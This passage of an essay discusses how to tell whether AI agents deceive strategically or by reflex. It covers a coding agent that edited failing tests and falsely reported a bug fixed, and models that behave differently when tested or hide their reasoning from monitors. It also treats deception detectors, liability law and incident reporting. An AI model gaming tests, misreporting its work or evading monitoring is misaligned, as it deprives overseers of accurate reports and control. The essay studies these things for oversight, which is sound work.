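| A reward that counted every pass, however the agent got it | Correct the scoring and retrain | A clearer instruction may not stop a habit |
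| A stable aim of making work look finished | Limit what the agent can change, check its other work, and retrain | Locking one file leaves other routes open |

It makes sense to try the easiest repair first. Clearer instructions take very little effort to write, and they changed what models did in the shutdown experiments. But a bad reward can produce either a habit or an aim, and correcting the reward afterwards may not remove an aim it produced.

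A stable aim is also harder to correct because the agent may respond to the attempt to correct it. Smith and colleagues compare strategic deception with flattery. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can measure how often it does so and adjust the training until the rate falls. A model that deceives strategically might behave well during measurement, so the measured rate could fall even though the model would still deceive them elsewhere. Rewards based on a model's chain of thought can make this worse by teaching the model to obscure its reasoning.

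### Why a deception detector is hard to test

Developers would therefore like a detector, perhaps a probe on the model's activations, that warns them of deception even when the behaviour looks innocent. To test it, they need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that researchers lacked such examples.

One definition of strategic deception is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve an outcome. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because she would play differently if she thought her opponent would see through it. Reflexive deception doesn't depend on what the other party believes. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably doing something similar. A detector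 could work on one kind of deception and fail on the other, since the two may have little in common inside the network.

To label an example as strategic, researchers have to know what the model believed and what it was aiming at. With an animal, they can usually guess the aim, because most animals want food, safety or a mate, and then infer the belief from what the animal does. With a language model, both are uncertain. Smith and colleagues give several cases where this makes the label doubtful:

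- A model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model that made the decisions. Its training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from those countries more critically. It may have been concealing its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues think the reflex more likely.
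- A test of honesty told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent whose facility had suffered a breach. When the president asked whether everything was secure, it said yes, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention". It may have been writing fiction, with no intention of fooling anyone.
- When the instructions told Gemini that it was another company's model, Qwen, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think the instructions had changed what it believed about itself. If so, its false answers were honest.
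- A user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help to build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted the user to believe the answer would have kept quiet.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Researchers would not need to know the model's aim, but they would still need to know what it believes. This method would also miss an agent that misleads people by leaving something out, as the coding agent would if its report didn't mention the tests.

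Researchers training a deception detector could take their labels from the chain of thought, where a model sometimes writes that it is going to deceive someone. This gives clear labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. But any deception the model didn't write down would be labelled honest, and a detector trained on these labels might recognise only the written plan.

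Training a known belief into a model doesn't help much, because researchers still have to check that the model believes it. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking about it.

Observing agents at work provides better evidence than conversing with them, because an agent may act in a way that contradicts what it says. But natural incidents have more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues think that models which edit tests to make them pass are probably deceiving reflexively. The fake accounts in the UK AISI incident are a more promising example of strategic deception.

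The remaining possibility is that a detector trained on simple deception will also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they point out that nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

They also suggest a test that doesn't require anyone to label which statements are lies. Two equally good models could play a game that rewards lying, with only one of them given a detector. If the model with the detector wins much more than half the games, the detector is useful. The researchers would have to check that the detector had not simply learned which role each player had, because in some games the role reveals who is likely to lie.

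Even with good labels, a detector that reads activations can succeed only if deception leaves a consistent trace in them. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often uses a particular kind of attack. Its opponents can learn to expect the attack, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because it chooses each move with a fresh search.

### Why law asks about intent

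If a driver hits a cyclist, the punishment depends heavily on the driver's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, distinguishes four levels of blame: purpose (the driver aimed at the cyclist), knowledge (the driver knew a collision would happen), recklessness (the driver knowingly took a serious risk) and negligence (the driver failed to look).

It also protects people who act in good faith. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without that rule, people might avoid criticising the powerful for fear of making an honest mistake.

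Legal intent often depends less on a person's state of mind than the word suggests. Gervais and Nay describe *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it was a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. In tort law, someone who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain can count as intending it. By that rule, Bratman's Strategic Bomber intends the children's deaths. A court could therefore find intent where a philosopher would find only a foreseen side effect, and its finding might not help an engineer predict what the agent will do next.

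### Risky agents without intentions

Rules that depend on intent work poorly when a program causes harm that no person intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. On their view, if a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician, it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot knew the claims were false. A rule that requires such knowledge might then leave nobody liable.

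One proposal is that the law presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the test would be whether the people who design, maintain and deploy the program took reasonable care. If a model makes up crimes about people, for example, its makers would have a duty to choose training data carefully, filter and test what the model writes, and fix problems as they come up. A company also shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

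Suppose customers lost money because of the wrong delivery dates. Under this proposal, a court would ask whether the company should have locked the test file or had someone review the changes, and whether the agent's maker had tested for this kind of cheating. It could answer both questions without knowing what the agent intended.

Gervais and Nay object to the idea that AI systems can't have intentions because they lack minds. They think people who hold this view underestimate how often the law already attributes intent to corporations, which don't have minds either. They argue that courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional whenever doing so serves the purpose of a particular rule, while people remain responsible for that conduct. Their disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is narrower than it sounds, because both pairs would ascribe intentions to programs and neither wants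 to hold the program itself responsible.

The best argument for objective standards doesn't depend on whether AI agents have intentions. Ayres and Balkin point out that asking about a person's actual state of mind protects human freedom, and that today's programs have no such freedom to protect. Their argument would hold even if we knew that the coding agent intended to mislead the developer.

A more practical difficulty is finding the responsible person. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan notes that AI agents sometimes act without any identifiable human who is responsible for them. Objective standards are little help to a victim who can't find anyone to hold to them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law. This could prevent some harm before anyone has to sue,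 but it brings back the question of intention, because an agent that has to avoid fraud needs some account of what would count as its own intent to deceive.

### How bills and reporting rules word it

Many American proposals from 2026 concern what people did or failed to do. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The criteria in *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) are whether the developer intentionally or recklessly caused the harm and whether it published a safety protocol. Under a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, whether an AI model is defective depends partly on whether its controls and testing are adequate. The bill defines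 an AI model as something that produces outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", which requires only a goal in the weak sense.

Some wording comes closer to describing what the model is trying to do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. One listed source of such a risk is "the model evading its developer's controls". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

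"Evading" and "to subvert" both suggest a purpose, so a developer could argue that its model acted only by reflex and that there was nothing to report. A reporting rule would be safer if it included reflexive deception, because regulators can't investigate incidents that developers don't report.

The SAFE AI Act raises a different problem of wording. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reporting, with civil penalties for violations, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

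The sensible reading of "unintended" is that the developer did not intend the action. If it meant that the model did not intend the action, a developer could avoid liability by showing that its model had attacked someone on purpose, and victims of the most dangerous behaviour would be the least likely to be compensated.

### The cost of each error

Someone who wrongly attributes an intention to an agent may spend months looking for a hidden aim when the instructions were just confusing. Saying "the agent decided to cheat" can also shift blame away from the people who rewarded every passed test and left the test file editable.

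People may be inclined to make this error. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes Justin Barrett's theory that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because failing to notice a predator is much more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one.

The opposite error can be just as serious. If the developer dismisses the edits as a glitch when the agent does intend to make bad work look finished, the next sign may be a failure that nobody catches in time. The right response therefore depends on both how likely the intention is and how much harm each error would do.

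Let p be the probability that the agent had the intention. Let M be the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Taking a precaution is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged, if

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should then take the precaution even if there is only a 15% chance that the agent had the intention.

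This assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, M falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to about 18%. The threshold also differs between precautions. Having someone read every changed test for a week takes little effort and may be justified at 1%. Withdrawing the agent from every project could do as much harm as it prevents, which would put the threshold at 50%.

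A detector can move the probability across the threshold, but only if developers know how often it is wrong. Suppose agents intend to mislead in 2% of sessions, and a detector flags 80% of those sessions and 5% of the others. A flagged session then has about a 25% chance of being deceptive:

0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

If the detector really flags 20% of the other sessions, the chance falls below 8%, which is less than the 10% needed to justify the precaution. Estimating these rates reliably requires the labelled examples that Smith and colleagues think are missing.

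A precaution can be justified on much weaker evidence than an accusation. If there is a 15% chance that an agent meant to deceive someone, the developer has good reason to check its work but no reason to write that it meant to deceive. This partly settles the dispute over whether high stakes justify weaker evidence, because high stakes can lower the threshold for acting without making the intention any more likely.

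### Judging only behaviour and harm

Developers could try to avoid the question by judging agents only on what they do. Three wrong dates in the test file are a defect whatever produced them, and customers who lose money need compensation either way. Behaviour is also easier to measure than intention. Smith and colleagues suggest it might be more fruitful to flag every false statement regardless of what the model believes, or to measure whether a model behaves differently when it is more obviously being tested.

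Many oversight decisions don't need a theory of the agent's mind. For example, a company can require review of all changes to tests, and a court could apply Ayres and Balkin's standards.

The approach works less well when a model recognises tests and behaves differently in use, as the blackmail experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests a model might.

Such a difference doesn't prove that the model intends to fool its testers. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether these models are strategic or just responding to a trigger. Either way, a purely behavioural test that doesn't include the phrase would miss the misbehaviour.

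Once the testers find the cue, the explanation matters again, because the developers must decide whether to remove that one cue or distrust good test results generally. If the model reacts to the cue by reflex, it should behave the same in tests as in use after the cue is removed. If it intends to pass the tests, it may look for another sign that it is being watched.

### Writing the incident report

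An incident report can make these decisions easier by separating facts from interpretation. "The model hid the bug from its developer" mixes the two, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that even experts beg the question this way. "The agent replaced three expected dates" describes the same step but leaves its purpose open.

If the report goes on to attribute an intention, it should name the holder, explain in ordinary words what it means by intending, and give the evidence for and against. It should also mention any obvious test that nobody has run yet, since readers may otherwise assume that the investigators tried it and found nothing. For the delivery program, the report might read:

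In this session, the agent replaced the correct dates in three failing tests with the program's own output, then incorrectly reported that the bug was fixed. We think the agent probably intended the tests to pass, meaning that it had settled on that result and was choosing its steps to reach it. It tried two repairs before it edited the tests. A habit of editing failing tests could also explain the edits, and we have not yet repeated the job with the test file locked. We found no step that was useful only for misleading the developer. We have not examined other sessions, so we draw no conclusion about other agents that run on the same network. Until we have repeated the job, a person will read every change this agent makes to a test.
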